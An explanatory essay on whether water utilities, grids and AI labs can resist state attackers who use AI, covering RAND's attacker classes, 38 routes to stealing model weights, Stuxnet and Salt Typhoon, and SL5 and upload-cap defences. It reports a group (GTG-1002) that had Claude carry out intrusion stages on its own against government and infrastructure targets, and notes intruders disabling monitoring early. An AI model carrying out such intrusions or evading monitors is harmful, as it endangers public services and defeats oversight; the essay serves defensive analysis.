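# Whether critical infrastructure and AI research labs can withstand determined attackers who use AI

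## The targets, the attackers and the arithmetic of the weakest link

Critical infrastructure means the systems a country cannot do without for long, such as water supply, electricity, hospitals and finance. Criminals and hostile states attack the computers that run these systems. More recently, they have also targeted the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), whose models cost a great deal to make but very little to copy. The attackers now use AI themselves, and people disagree about whether water companies, grid operators and AI developers can withstand those who are well funded.

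Some security specialists hold that the most capable states always get in. Others think an organisation can build defences that stop even those states, if it accepts the sacrifices involved. Some people expect AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers, and some think keeping intruders out matters less than keeping the water running once they are inside.

The dispute concerns determined attackers, who choose a particular target, have money, skill and time, and keep trying after failures. Most everyday computer criminals move on to an easier target when they meet good defences. Being better protected than other organisations therefore helps against ordinary criminals but not against determined attackers.

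Determined attackers often target infrastructure. The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) linked 200 attacks on British infrastructure in the first five months of 2026 to hostile states, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. The NCSC also traced three-quarters of the previous year's attacks on infrastructure to such states. In November it told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on infrastructure within two years and said China was probably the best equipped to carry one out, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026).

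### What the attackers are after

An attacker who targets a water company or a power grid mainly wants to disrupt it now or to be able to disrupt it in a later crisis. These utilities run their machinery with operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical processes. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers wired to machines, do much of the direct control. A PLC reads a sensor, such as one that measures the water level in a tank, runs a short program, and switches a pump on or off. Operators in a control room monitor and command many of these devices, often across long distances.

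NIST, the US standards agency, lists in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) what can go wrong once an intruder reaches this equipment. Operators can lose the ability to monitor or control the plant. The intruder can change commands or alarm thresholds, feed operators false readings to make them take the wrong action, or interfere with the safety systems that protect human life. Disruption can also spread to other infrastructure that depends on the plant.

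OT systems used to be hard to reach because they stood alone and ran on special hardware with their own protocols. Operators have since connected them to office networks and rebuilt them on standard computers and operating systems, so most of that isolation is gone. The equipment also stays in service for a long time, and engineers cannot install software fixes immediately because they must first test them under field conditions. A physical key switch protects many PLCs, and NIST advises operators to leave it in the "Run" position except while someone is reprogramming the device.

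Attackers who target an AI lab more often want to copy something, most obviously the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both large models of their day. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense. He needs only the computers to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and a description of the model's structure, which he might infer from the weights. He can also run his copy without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

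A lab's research know-how is worth stealing for another reason. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND study that builds on the earlier one, points out that stolen weights give a thief one working model, while a better training method improves every model he builds afterwards. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A training recipe is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, although a thief who lacks them could still sell it to somebody who has them. Know-how is also far harder to guard than weights, because weights run to terabytes and a valuable idea may fit into a few sentences of conversation.

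An attacker could also commit sabotage by corrupting a model during training or knocking out the computers that run it. Both RAND studies largely leave this aside, so their scales and lists apply mainly to theft and can be applied to sabotage only by extension.

### Five sizes of attacker and five levels of defence

Arguments about security often go wrong because "a sophisticated attacker" can mean a clever student or a foreign intelligence service. RAND therefore sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matched them with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given security level can probably stop attacks in the class with the same number.

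| Level | What the attacker has | An example | What the matching security level offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 / SL1 | One person with limited professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker | Likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2 / SL2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for easy victims | Likely stops most opportunistic professional efforts |
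| OC3 / SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with far less money and real access | A well-known criminal hacking group, or a disgruntled employee | Likely stops crime syndicates and insiders |
| OC4 / SL4 | 100 people from several trades, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources such as legal cover | A leading state-sponsored hacking group | Likely stops most standard operations by leading state institutions |
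| OC5 / SL5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | One of the few operations a top state ranks above all others | Could plausibly stop most top-priority operations |

The largest attacker budget is a million times the smallest, and the OC5 budget is a hundred times the OC4 budget. OC4 covers routine state operations. The top cyber nations can each run more than 100 of these a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. RAND writes that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attacker, but only that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. Some of the measures at SL4 and SL5 may be unattainable without a government's help.

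A water company can use RAND's OC classes as they stand, but it will not find its own checklist under SL3, because RAND wrote its lists of protective measures for AI labs. The classes rate attackers by what a human team of a certain size could do, whatever the attacker's actual headcount. If AI lets one person do the work of ten professionals, that person is an OC3 attacker with an OC1 budget, and a defender who planned for hobbyists has the wrong defences.

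RAND also counted the ways in. Its list for stealing weights holds 38 attack routes in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the target's machines (4 routes)
- abusing existing passwords and accounts (4)
- breaking the access control system itself (4)
- going around the main security system, for instance through a forgotten copy of the data (3)
- routes peculiar to AI systems (5)
- unusual access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping or crossing an air gap, the physical separation of a network from all others (3)
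- physical access, from a planted device to a military takeover (7)
- suppliers (3)
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion (5)

The last four categories contain 18 of the 38 routes and fall largely outside what most people think of as hacking. Eight routes are probably beyond any attacker below OC4, but nearly anyone could use some of the others. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a device, and experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated exposed passwords and misconfigured systems as feasible routes even for amateurs. The list grows to 44 routes for research know-how, partly because people can overhear an idea or read it off a screen.

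Strength in one category gives no protection in the others. An attacker can still get into an organisation with perfect software by bribing an administrator. Security people call the attacker's easiest route the weakest link, and it limits how secure the whole organisation can be.

### The course of an intrusion

A real campaign combines several of these routes. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps the standard catalogue of attackers' methods, divides an intrusion into 14 stages, from reconnaissance to final impact. These stages can be grouped into four steps: finding a way in, gaining access rights, moving through the network, and reaching the goal. Attackers hide their activity throughout.

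Part of what AI adds at each step is documented. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorts the activity of 832 accounts into MITRE's stages. Anthropic had banned these accounts from its Claude models for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample includes only customers of one company whom it caught and who left enough detail to classify. It also covers only generally available models, so it leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model that approached the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws.

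**Finding a way in.** The attacker studies the target, prepares tools, and gets a first foothold through a software flaw, a stolen password or a deceived employee. AI mostly makes this stage faster and cheaper. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware. Models can also search software for flaws, which NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* describes as equally useful to developers and to attackers, who can then exploit more systems faster. Some of these flaws are zero-days, which attackers can use before the maker has issued a fix, but many are not. After a maker announces a flaw, defenders have a short time to repair it before attackers strike, and Tech Monitor reported a British government forecast that AI would shorten that time further by 2027. Old equipment is most at risk. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on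 UK Infrastructure*, the UK's NCSC thinks that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in ageing technology at scale.

**Gaining rights.** An intruder usually starts with limited access, perhaps through a junior employee's login, and looks for a way to become an administrator. This step requires detailed knowledge of particular systems, which AI can supply on demand. Only 22.5% of the accounts used a model to gain rights or do the final damage, well below the share that used one to prepare tools.

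**Moving through the network.** After breaking into one machine, an intruder moves through the network to the machines that matter, which specialists call lateral movement. In January 2024 the NCSC expected AI to give attackers little or no help with this. Two years later, using AI for it was still rare in Anthropic's records, at 54 accounts of 832 (6.5%), but those 54 were the most worrying group. Guru and colleagues scored every account from 0 to 100 for how dangerous its use of AI was, and accounts that used AI for lateral movement averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample. Use was also shifting toward activity inside networks. Between the first and second half of the year, requests for help with phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving access) fell by 8.6%, while requests for help listing the user accounts on a network the intruder had already entered rose by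 8.9%.

To reach their goal at an AI lab, attackers have to get the data out. Terabytes of weights take time to copy and may show up as unusual traffic, so RAND's SL4 includes hardware that caps how fast data can leave. In a plant, attackers have to affect the physical process. Attacks on industrial systems have two extra stages for this, which Palo Alto Networks, a security company, lists from MITRE's industrial catalogue: stopping the alarms and safety systems from responding, and interfering with control of the process.

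AI can also coordinate the steps of an attack in place of people. One group in the Anthropic data, which the company labels GTG-1002 and exposed in November 2025, used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many. Unlike them, the group had software that let Claude carry out the stages in sequence and choose each next move by itself. It broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. A team of people has to be paid to keep trying, gets bored, and has other targets waiting, whereas a program that runs the whole chain can start again the next day for the price of the computing time.

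In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC says AI is unlikely to change fundamentally what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

### Two sums

Suppose an attacker can try 38 routes, each of which succeeds 2% of the time. Suppose also that the routes are independent, so that the result on one tells us nothing about the result on another. Any single route fails with probability 0.98. All of them fail with probability 0.98^38, or about 46%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

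1 − 0.98^38 ≈ 54%.

The 2% is an invented figure, since RAND rates its routes on a rough five-point scale, but the risk compounds across routes whatever the figure. A defender with a 98% chance of holding each route is more likely than not to be breached. To bring the overall risk down to 5%, the defender would have to limit attacks on each route to about one success in 740 tries.

If one of the 38 routes has a 50% chance of success and the other 37 stay at 2%, the same formula gives the attacker a 76% chance of getting in. Closing the weakest route completely lowers that to 53%, while closing the other 37 instead lowers it to 50%. Fixing the weakest route therefore helps nearly as much as fixing all the others, but the defender has to know which route it is.

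Now take the attacker's side. He is in, and must complete 32 steps to reach his goal, the length of an attack on one simulated company network that serves as a test for AI. At each step he has a 90% chance of going unnoticed, which sounds comfortable. His chance of going unnoticed all the way is

0.9^32 ≈ 3%.

Having many possible routes helps the attacker, but each step along a route gives the defender another chance to detect the intrusion. The best short argument for dividing a network into separate parts is that each barrier adds steps. With only ten steps, the same intruder would stay hidden 35% of the time.

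The second calculation is also very sensitive to small improvements in the attacker's skill. If AI helps him escape notice 95% of the time at each step, his chance of getting through all 32 steps unnoticed rises from 3% to 19%. At 99%, it rises to 72%. Long chains therefore protect a defender well only if the attacker has a meaningful chance of being noticed at each step.

If an attacker tries 38 separate routes, each with 32 steps, and goes unnoticed 90% of the time at each step, he has about a 73% chance of completing at least one route undetected. This figure is correct only if every route and every step is independent of the others. They are not, so the true chance could be lower or higher.

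Weaknesses on different routes share causes. A company that neglects its updates probably neglects its passwords and its visitors' book as well. Suppose half of all organisations have a 0.5% risk on each route and the other half 3.5%, so that the average is still 2%. The careful half is then breached 17% of the time and the careless half 74%. The overall average falls to about 46%, but neither half is close to that average. One route can also open another, as when a bribed employee hands over a password, which makes the defender's position worse than it would be if the routes were separate. A failed attempt can also change the odds on later ones, either by alerting the defender, who then watches every other route more closely, or by teaching the attacker something. RAND notes that its scores describe a single operation, and that many operations against the same target have a better chance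 that one of them gets through.

For the steps, the lack of independence mostly favours the attacker. The 3% figure assumes 32 separate chances of detection, but in practice the same monitoring software may watch all 32 steps, and an intruder who disables it at the start has little to fear afterwards. In the extreme case, his chance of staying hidden is 90%, the chance of getting past the first check. Attackers know this, and 54.9% of the accounts in the Anthropic data used AI to help impair the target's defences, far more than used it for lateral movement. Even if an alarm goes off at step 20, a fast attacker will have finished if nobody reads it until Monday morning. The long chain helps the defender only if the checks are independent and a person or an automated system reacts in time.

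### Three meanings of "withstand"

Withstanding an attack can mean keeping the attacker out, catching him inside before he reaches his goal, or keeping the service running or restoring it quickly even if he largely reaches it. The third is what engineers mean by resilience. NIST wants all three from operators of OT. Its objectives include restricting access to networks and devices, detecting events early enough to break the attack chain, and maintaining critical functions during the disruption and restoring the rest afterwards. NIST describes incidents as inevitable and says a well-designed plant can switch from full automation to an emergency mode with more human involvement, and from there to manual operation.

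People who disagree about whether infrastructure or AI labs can withstand attackers often mean different things by "withstand". The calculation for keeping attackers out looks bad for the defender. The calculation for catching them looks better, as long as the checks are separate. Neither calculation measures resilience, which depends on spare parts, backups and people who still know how to turn a valve by hand.

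Resilience is also where the two kinds of target differ most. A water company can lose its control system and still supply water. Resilience helps a lab against sabotage, because it can rebuild a wrecked computing cluster, but it helps very little against theft, because nobody can recall a copied file. RAND counts at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. RAND's security levels measure how well a system thwarts an attacker, and don't measure how well an organisation can carry on without that system. A small utility with SL1 defences and pumps that its staff can run by hand might be better off after an OC4 attack than an SL3 lab whose weights have been stolen.

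## The case that a determined state always gets in

Pessimists about defence against the most capable states usually argue like this:

1. A large organisation has more ways in than anybody there can list.
2. A top state can try all of them, for years if necessary.
3. The state needs to succeed only once.
4. Therefore, keeping it out fails in the end.

Some practitioners say that no security can keep out a determined state. Some of the 32 experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report on model weights came close to saying the same, claiming that "no system could ever present a significant hurdle" to an OC5 operation, the kind a leading state reserves for a few targets. Others thought that SL3, the level meant for criminal gangs and disloyal employees, would stop everyone. The experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals but disagreed about states, whose most advanced operations stay secret.

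RAND itself took the narrower view that nobody using "off-the-shelf solutions and standard industry principles" could yet defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, attributes the same view to "some experts" in very similar words, so the claim probably comes from RAND and isn't independent support.

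History supports the claim that no defender can list every route. Electronic equipment gives off faint radiation, and someone who picks it up can work out part of what the equipment is processing. The researcher Wim van Eck published this in 1985. Lahav and Nevo, two of the RAND report's authors, say in their talk *The AI Security Landscape* that states had used the method since the Second World War. For about four decades, a careful company could have closed every route it knew of and still left this one open.

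Top states also have the resources to keep trying. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 alone, and a director of the FBI has implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. RAND explains that the cost of a single attack is a poor guide to what such states can do. A state that already has a stock of usable software flaws spends very little to use one again, so it could target a single victim through a popular browser even if such a flaw might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. China has an extra source of flaws, because its law obliges anyone with a presence in the country to report newly found ones to the government. Lahav and Nevo say the government then passes them to its hackers.

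### What RAND's experts estimated

RAND's experts scored each class of attacker's chance of success on each of the 38 routes to stealing weights. They gave OC5 attackers the top score, a chance above 80%, on 20 routes, OC4 attackers on nine, and OC3 attackers on two. The table lists eight of the routes.

| Route | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving an employee | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
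| Finding and using a single zero-day | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Tampering with outside code that the target builds on | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Bribing an employee | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
| Reaching into an air-gapped network | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Exploiting weak encryption or authentication in the access control system | 20–40% | 40–60% | 40–60% |
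| Breaking physical protection built into hardware | up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

A state seldom needs to break a cipher if it can bribe someone who has the password. All five routes in RAND's human intelligence category, such as bribery and extortion, get the top score at OC5, while the cryptographic route does not.

For the table, RAND assumed that the target was an average technology company at SL1, the lowest level, and counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. A score above 80% therefore doesn't mean a chance above 80% of stealing the weights, and the scores don't show how a target at SL5 would fare. But for routes that exist to beat one particular defence, RAND assumed that the target had that defence, so the air gap figures are more informative than most of the others. They suggest that isolation holds up fairly well against routine state operations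 and much less well against the top ones.

RAND thought in 2024 that its scores might already be too low, because states probably know attack routes that its experts did not. The scores also predate AI systems that can run much of an intrusion by themselves.

RAND wrote, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." But its list of SL5 measures left out any that required new research or might not work, so the obstacle in 2024 was that nobody had yet developed the equipment and the organisation. Pessimists need the stronger claim that nobody could ever reach SL5.

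The lead author, Sella Nevo, has since become somewhat more hopeful. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay that cites sources from 2025, he wrote that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority state operation. He thought the United States would be years away from managing this even if its security came to depend on it. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era*, an interview from July 2026, he still calls the task "extremely difficult", but says RAND has now given the US government and AI labs designs, not yet tested against attackers, for data centres that would be robust against the most capable states.

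The outlook is worse for research know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, whose study Nevo also co-wrote, think isolating it completely is extremely difficult and "possibly even infeasible". RAND's view of this asset is not far from the pessimists' view.

### Three breaches

Stuxnet, a computer worm that specialists widely attribute to the United States and Israel, got into the control network of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, even though the plant was partly underground and guarded and the network was kept off the internet. Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs) ran the plant's centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it, and operators monitored the centrifuges on screens.

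The air gap failed because the plant depended on outside engineers and contractors, who had to bring files and equipment across it. Symantec, an antivirus company, traced Stuxnet's recorded infections back to five organisations in Iran. Journalists reported in 2019 that Dutch intelligence had recruited an engineer who helped get an early version inside. The monitoring also failed, because the worm showed operators normal readings while it interfered with the centrifuges. Around the end of 2009, Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges, probably because of Stuxnet. It replaced them within months and kept enriching uranium. A Belarusian antivirus firm found the worm in June 2010, by which time it had spread far beyond the plant.

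**The Shadow Brokers.** In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing a collection of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on electronic communications. The NSA ought to be one of the hardest organisations in the world to steal from, because it vets its staff, keeps secret work on separate networks, and knows how attackers operate from its own hacking.

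The public still does not know which defence failed. Outsiders have suggested a disloyal employee, a contractor who took work home, or a server on which NSA hackers had left their tools after an operation. Symantec later found that a Chinese group had used versions of some of the tools before the Shadow Brokers released them, possibly after capturing them during an NSA attack. If so, at least two parties obtained some of the same tools by different routes. Security at the NSA's headquarters can do little to protect tools that the agency regularly uses on other people's computers.

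Others suffered most of the damage. Microsoft had fixed the Windows flaw behind the most harmful tool a month before the tool became public in April 2017, but many organisations had not installed the fix. Attackers built the tool into two self-spreading programs, WannaCry and NotPetya. WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts. NotPetya caused damage estimated at more than $10 billion.

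In late 2024 the White House said that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into nine American telecommunications companies. The companies had professional security teams and commercial security products, and their networks have to connect to practically everything.

The failures were mostly in routine maintenance. American and allied agencies reported in August 2025 that the group had succeeded with publicly known flaws and that they had not seen it use any zero-days. At one company, a single administrator account could reach more than 100,000 routers. Cisco, which makes much of the equipment, found that the intruders had stayed in one network for over three years. The intruders collected records of who had called whom for more than a million people and listened to the calls of a much smaller number, including political figures. They also reached the systems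 that telephone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. According to The Cipher Brief, US officials responded by recommending that Americans use encrypted messaging.

Salt Typhoon is poor evidence that the best possible defence must fail, because the companies' defences were far below that standard. It does support the claim that a large organisation cannot keep track of all the ways into its network. One account had access to 100,000 routers, a problem that is easy to fix once somebody notices it.

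### From getting in to reaching the goal

The argument leaves out what an attacker must do after getting in, which is to find what he wants and get it out before anyone stops him. Russian hackers who reached the Pentagon through SolarWinds, a software supplier, copied some Pentagon documents, but as Nevo points out in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an 80,000 Hours interview from 2024, that does not mean they could copy all of them. Salt Typhoon got inside the telephone companies but could not read messages that the sender's phone had encrypted. At Natanz, the attackers crossed the air gap and compromised the controllers and the operators' screens, but Iran kept its enrichment programme.

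None of this is much reassurance to a lab, because an attacker who wants one file only has to reach it once. The Shadow Brokers case shows how little the owner can do after a theft.

The claim that persistence must win in the end also depends on how the odds change over time. Suppose a state has a 10% chance of stealing a secret in any one year. Over ten years its chance is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%,

and it comes ever closer to certainty after that. Now suppose the defender improves quickly enough to halve the chance every year, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The state's total chance then never rises above about 19%, however long it keeps trying. The figures are invented, but the pessimists need the first pattern and have not shown that defenders are stuck with it. If attackers improve faster than defenders, of course, the odds get worse than 65%.

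Some secrets also expire. With a 1% risk each year, a secret that matters for only three years has a 3% chance of being stolen while it still matters. Model weights lose commercial value as better models come out, which helps a lab that worries about competitors but helps less against someone who wants to do harm. In the same interview, Nevo says that if a model can help someone do something terrible, he doesn't much care that its developer has a better one a few months later. A power grid remains at risk indefinitely because people will keep needing it.

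The public usually hears of a state's attack because it made some progress and somebody later discovered it. Neither side has much reason to announce a failed attack, and nobody outside the attacking state can count the successful ones that stay hidden. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that public records understate how often such attacks happen and how feasible they are, which seems right. But three famous breaches can't establish how often such attacks succeed, because that also requires knowing how many failed.

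Some secrets do appear to have held. Thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, yet Germany did not find out during the Second World War that Britain was reading its Enigma messages. The Soviet Union did find out, because John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley, was spying for it. British government mathematicians worked out public-key cryptography, the basis of secure communication on the internet, in the early 1970s, and their employer kept it secret until 1997. Meanwhile, academics had discovered it independently. No security measure can prevent independent discovery, and AI labs have good reason to worry about it. No outsider is publicly known to have taken control of an American nuclear weapon through its command system.

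A pessimist can answer that the owner of a stolen secret often doesn't know it was stolen. For decades, more than 100 governments bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned. Those governments would have thought their messages were still secret.

Nuclear command systems also have advantages that most organisations lack. Few people have access to them, they rarely change, and they have no customers. Lahav and Nevo observe that some of the leading AI developers are essentially startups, whose products have to connect to the internet and serve users worldwide.

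The argument does justify assuming, for planning purposes, that a top state will get into any organisation that matters to it, has to stay connected and relies on ordinary commercial products. Most large utilities fit that description. RAND cites a 2023 US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies could already penetrate and disrupt American infrastructure. AI labs also fit the description for as long as they work in today's kind of facilities.

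The evidence doesn't show that a determined state always gets in. The claim is also hard to test, because a pessimist can say that any defense that seems to have worked missed a theft. People who believe SL5 works have a similar problem, since only a few governments could mount an OC5 attack to test whether a building's defenses would stop it.

Even a defence that would fail against an OC5 attack is worth having. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that perfect security does not exist but that "there is very much such a thing as better security", because each improvement raises the resources an attacker needs. A top state can mount only a few OC5 attacks, so it has to decide whether a target that requires one is worth it. This protection depends on skilled attackers being scarce. Nevo said in his July interview with RAND that AI models that let unskilled people break into a whole business network might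 spread within a year. If AI can eventually also replace the thousand specialists behind an OC5 operation, states will no longer have to choose their targets so carefully.

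## The case that security against top states can be built

Engineers who think an AI lab could hold off a top state mostly agree with pessimists that nobody can list every way into a large organisation. They propose to keep the most valuable models in a much smaller place, with few people, little software and one narrow connection to the rest of the company. They would also limit how much data can leave, even if an attacker controls the computers inside. A lab that does this gives up a lot, because staff can no longer run whatever code they like near the models, and the lab can no longer serve those models to the public over the internet.

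### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan of this kind. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that began work in March 2025. About 100 people work on the task force's technical side, including security engineers from leading AI labs. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, with a warning that the people listed don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

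Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker at RAND's OC5 level, with 1,000 specialists, $1 billion and access that their state has built up over decades. The defender is a lab close to automating its own AI research, which they expect to get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Their case depends heavily on this expectation, because a model that outsiders never use is far easier to secure.

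The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. An overlay repeats entries from the catalogue and adds what a special case requires, so an organisation that already follows the catalogue can see what is new. The draft covers 43 controls from 10 of the catalogue's families. Eleven protect systems and communications, and nine deal with suppliers. A lab would need many more controls to reach SL5, including most of those in existing high-security standards.

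Thiergart and colleagues began with these 43 because they take the longest. A lab can change its password rules in an afternoon, but it can't easily add shielding to a finished data centre. Chip makers have to build in security features before a design goes to the factory, so a lab has to ask for them years before it needs them. Vetting staff for the most sensitive jobs requires an organisation that most labs don't yet have.

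The task force wants labs to prepare the slow parts of SL5 now, while working as usual, so they can switch to it within six months of deciding to. It hopes to make this possible by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, gives a range of three to six months for the switch in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It thinks labs will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5 unless something changes. In her talk *Security*, task force co-leader Thiergart (2025) said the effort was "probably about three years late", but she thought it could still succeed.

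The delay before switching gives attackers time to get in first. A state that expects a lab to move to a secure site in 2028 has a strong incentive to break in before then, and a hidden foothold in a chip, a program or the staff could survive the move. Inspecting hardware and testing software before they enter the new site reduces this danger, but the lab would be looking for tampering by people assumed to be years ahead of public knowledge.

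### Inside the building

All the equipment sits in rooms like those US intelligence agencies use. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken enclosure, with no windows unless safety rules require them. Shielding blocks the faint radiation that van Eck wrote about, and separate power equipment stops anyone from reading the computers' activity off the power line. The rules forbid wireless devices, cameras and microphones. Visitors pass through two interlocking doors, and at least two people with the highest level of vetting must be present at all times. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, today's data centre standards rarely require enough protection against such radiation outside classified sites, so a lab couldn't get this shielding just by ordering a standard building.

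The internal network has no connection to the internet. It may link several buildings if traffic between them is encrypted twice, by devices from two different makers, so that a flaw in one maker's product doesn't expose it.

This network contains smaller ones, which Thiergart and colleagues call Weight Enclaves. They hold only the machines that need direct access to the weights to train a model, run it or study its internals. Programs must be tested and cryptographically signed before they can run there, and nobody may write code in an enclave and run it immediately. Researchers, and AI models doing research, run their experiments outside the enclave in confined environments. Each enclave stays within one building, and any data too large for its low-bandwidth outgoing connection has to leave on an encrypted disk. This could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, and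 Thiergart and colleagues ask in their draft for ideas on how to get round this.

Even in an enclave, the weights are vulnerable while the model is running. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the move, but a processor must decrypt data to calculate with it, and whoever controls the host computer can usually read its memory. Confidential computing tries to close this gap. In the version the draft calls for, an AI chip works roughly as follows:

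1. It proves to the sender, using a key that the factory built into it, that it is a genuine chip running approved firmware.
2. It receives the data in encrypted form and shuts the host computer out of the relevant memory.
3. It decrypts the data inside the chip and does the calculation.
4. It encrypts the result before it lets the host read memory again.

An intruder who has taken over the host would then see only scrambled data. Thiergart and colleagues say that current chips fall short of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, keeping the host out of memory depends partly on the host's own processor, and the makers of commercial chips don't promise protection against physical attack. An intruder might also leak data by combining approved operations that are each harmless alone. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, likewise proposes new hardware protection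 for weights where today's confidential computing isn't strong enough. This part of SL5 therefore needs products that labs can't yet buy.

### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are much larger than most secrets, and defenders can take advantage of that. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt proposed, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, that labs cap the total amount of data leaving the machines that hold the weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, however the attacker got in.

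The cap is the best answer to the pessimists' point about unlisted routes, because it works as well against a zero-day the defenders don't know about as against a stolen password, as long as the thief uses the network. Guards and searches have to stop a thief who carries out a disk. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so that an intruder who controls the software can't raise it, but they have not yet decided what the limit should be.

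Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, which is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, and the cap is 1 megabit per second, or 10⁶ bits. The copy then takes

1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10⁶ = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 185 days.

At 100 kilobits per second the theft takes ten times as long, about five years, and by then the model would probably have lost most of its commercial value. The defender also gets more time to notice, and the table assumes a 1% chance of noticing on any given day.

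| Cap on outgoing data | What it can carry in a day | Time for 2 terabytes to leave | Chance that nobody notices in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobits per second | 1 gigabyte | 5 years | about 1 in 120 million |
| 1 megabit per second | 11 gigabytes | 185 days | 16% |
| 10 megabits per second | 108 gigabytes | 19 days | 83% |
| 93 megabits per second | 1 terabyte | 2 days | 98% |

The 1% figure is invented, and the last column is too optimistic if the intruder can switch off the monitoring on the first day. The table is too pessimistic in another way, because it assumes the thief uses the whole connection, and a lab would soon notice that no legitimate data was getting out. A thief who used only a hundredth of the connection would need 200 days even in the bottom row.

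The bottom row is roughly what a large public service needs. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, an essay about the work of Rinberg and colleagues, makes a rough estimate that OpenAI sends out about a terabyte of text a day. A commenter who redid the sum got 1 to 10 terabytes a day for each data centre. Images, sound and video need much more. Demand also varies during the day, and a cap has to leave room for the peak.

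A lab that uses its model only internally needs much less bandwidth. If 1,000 researchers shared 1 megabit per second, each could receive almost 11 megabytes of text a day, or nearly two million words. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing this further by keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave, or by sending out only a plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside would carry out.

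A lab could serve more people under the same cap by compressing the text. It would put a copy of the same small, non-secret model on each side of the connection. The small model predicts the next word, and where it predicts well, the protected side has to send almost nothing. Rinberg and colleagues shrank real chatbot conversations to 18% of their original size this way, and to 9% with small models adapted to particular topics. That would let a lab lower its cap about tenfold. When they also asked the model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible, answers to mathematics and coding problems shrank to about 3% of their original size.

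In a much more extreme method, a weaker model outside drafts an answer, and the stronger, protected model answers ten yes-or-no questions about the draft, so only ten bits leave. In tests, this help let the weaker model solve between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had failed and the protected model could solve, depending on the test. But on the easier mathematics and science tests, the weaker model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so most of that gain came from checking its work rather than from the protected model's knowledge. The method isn't ready for customers.

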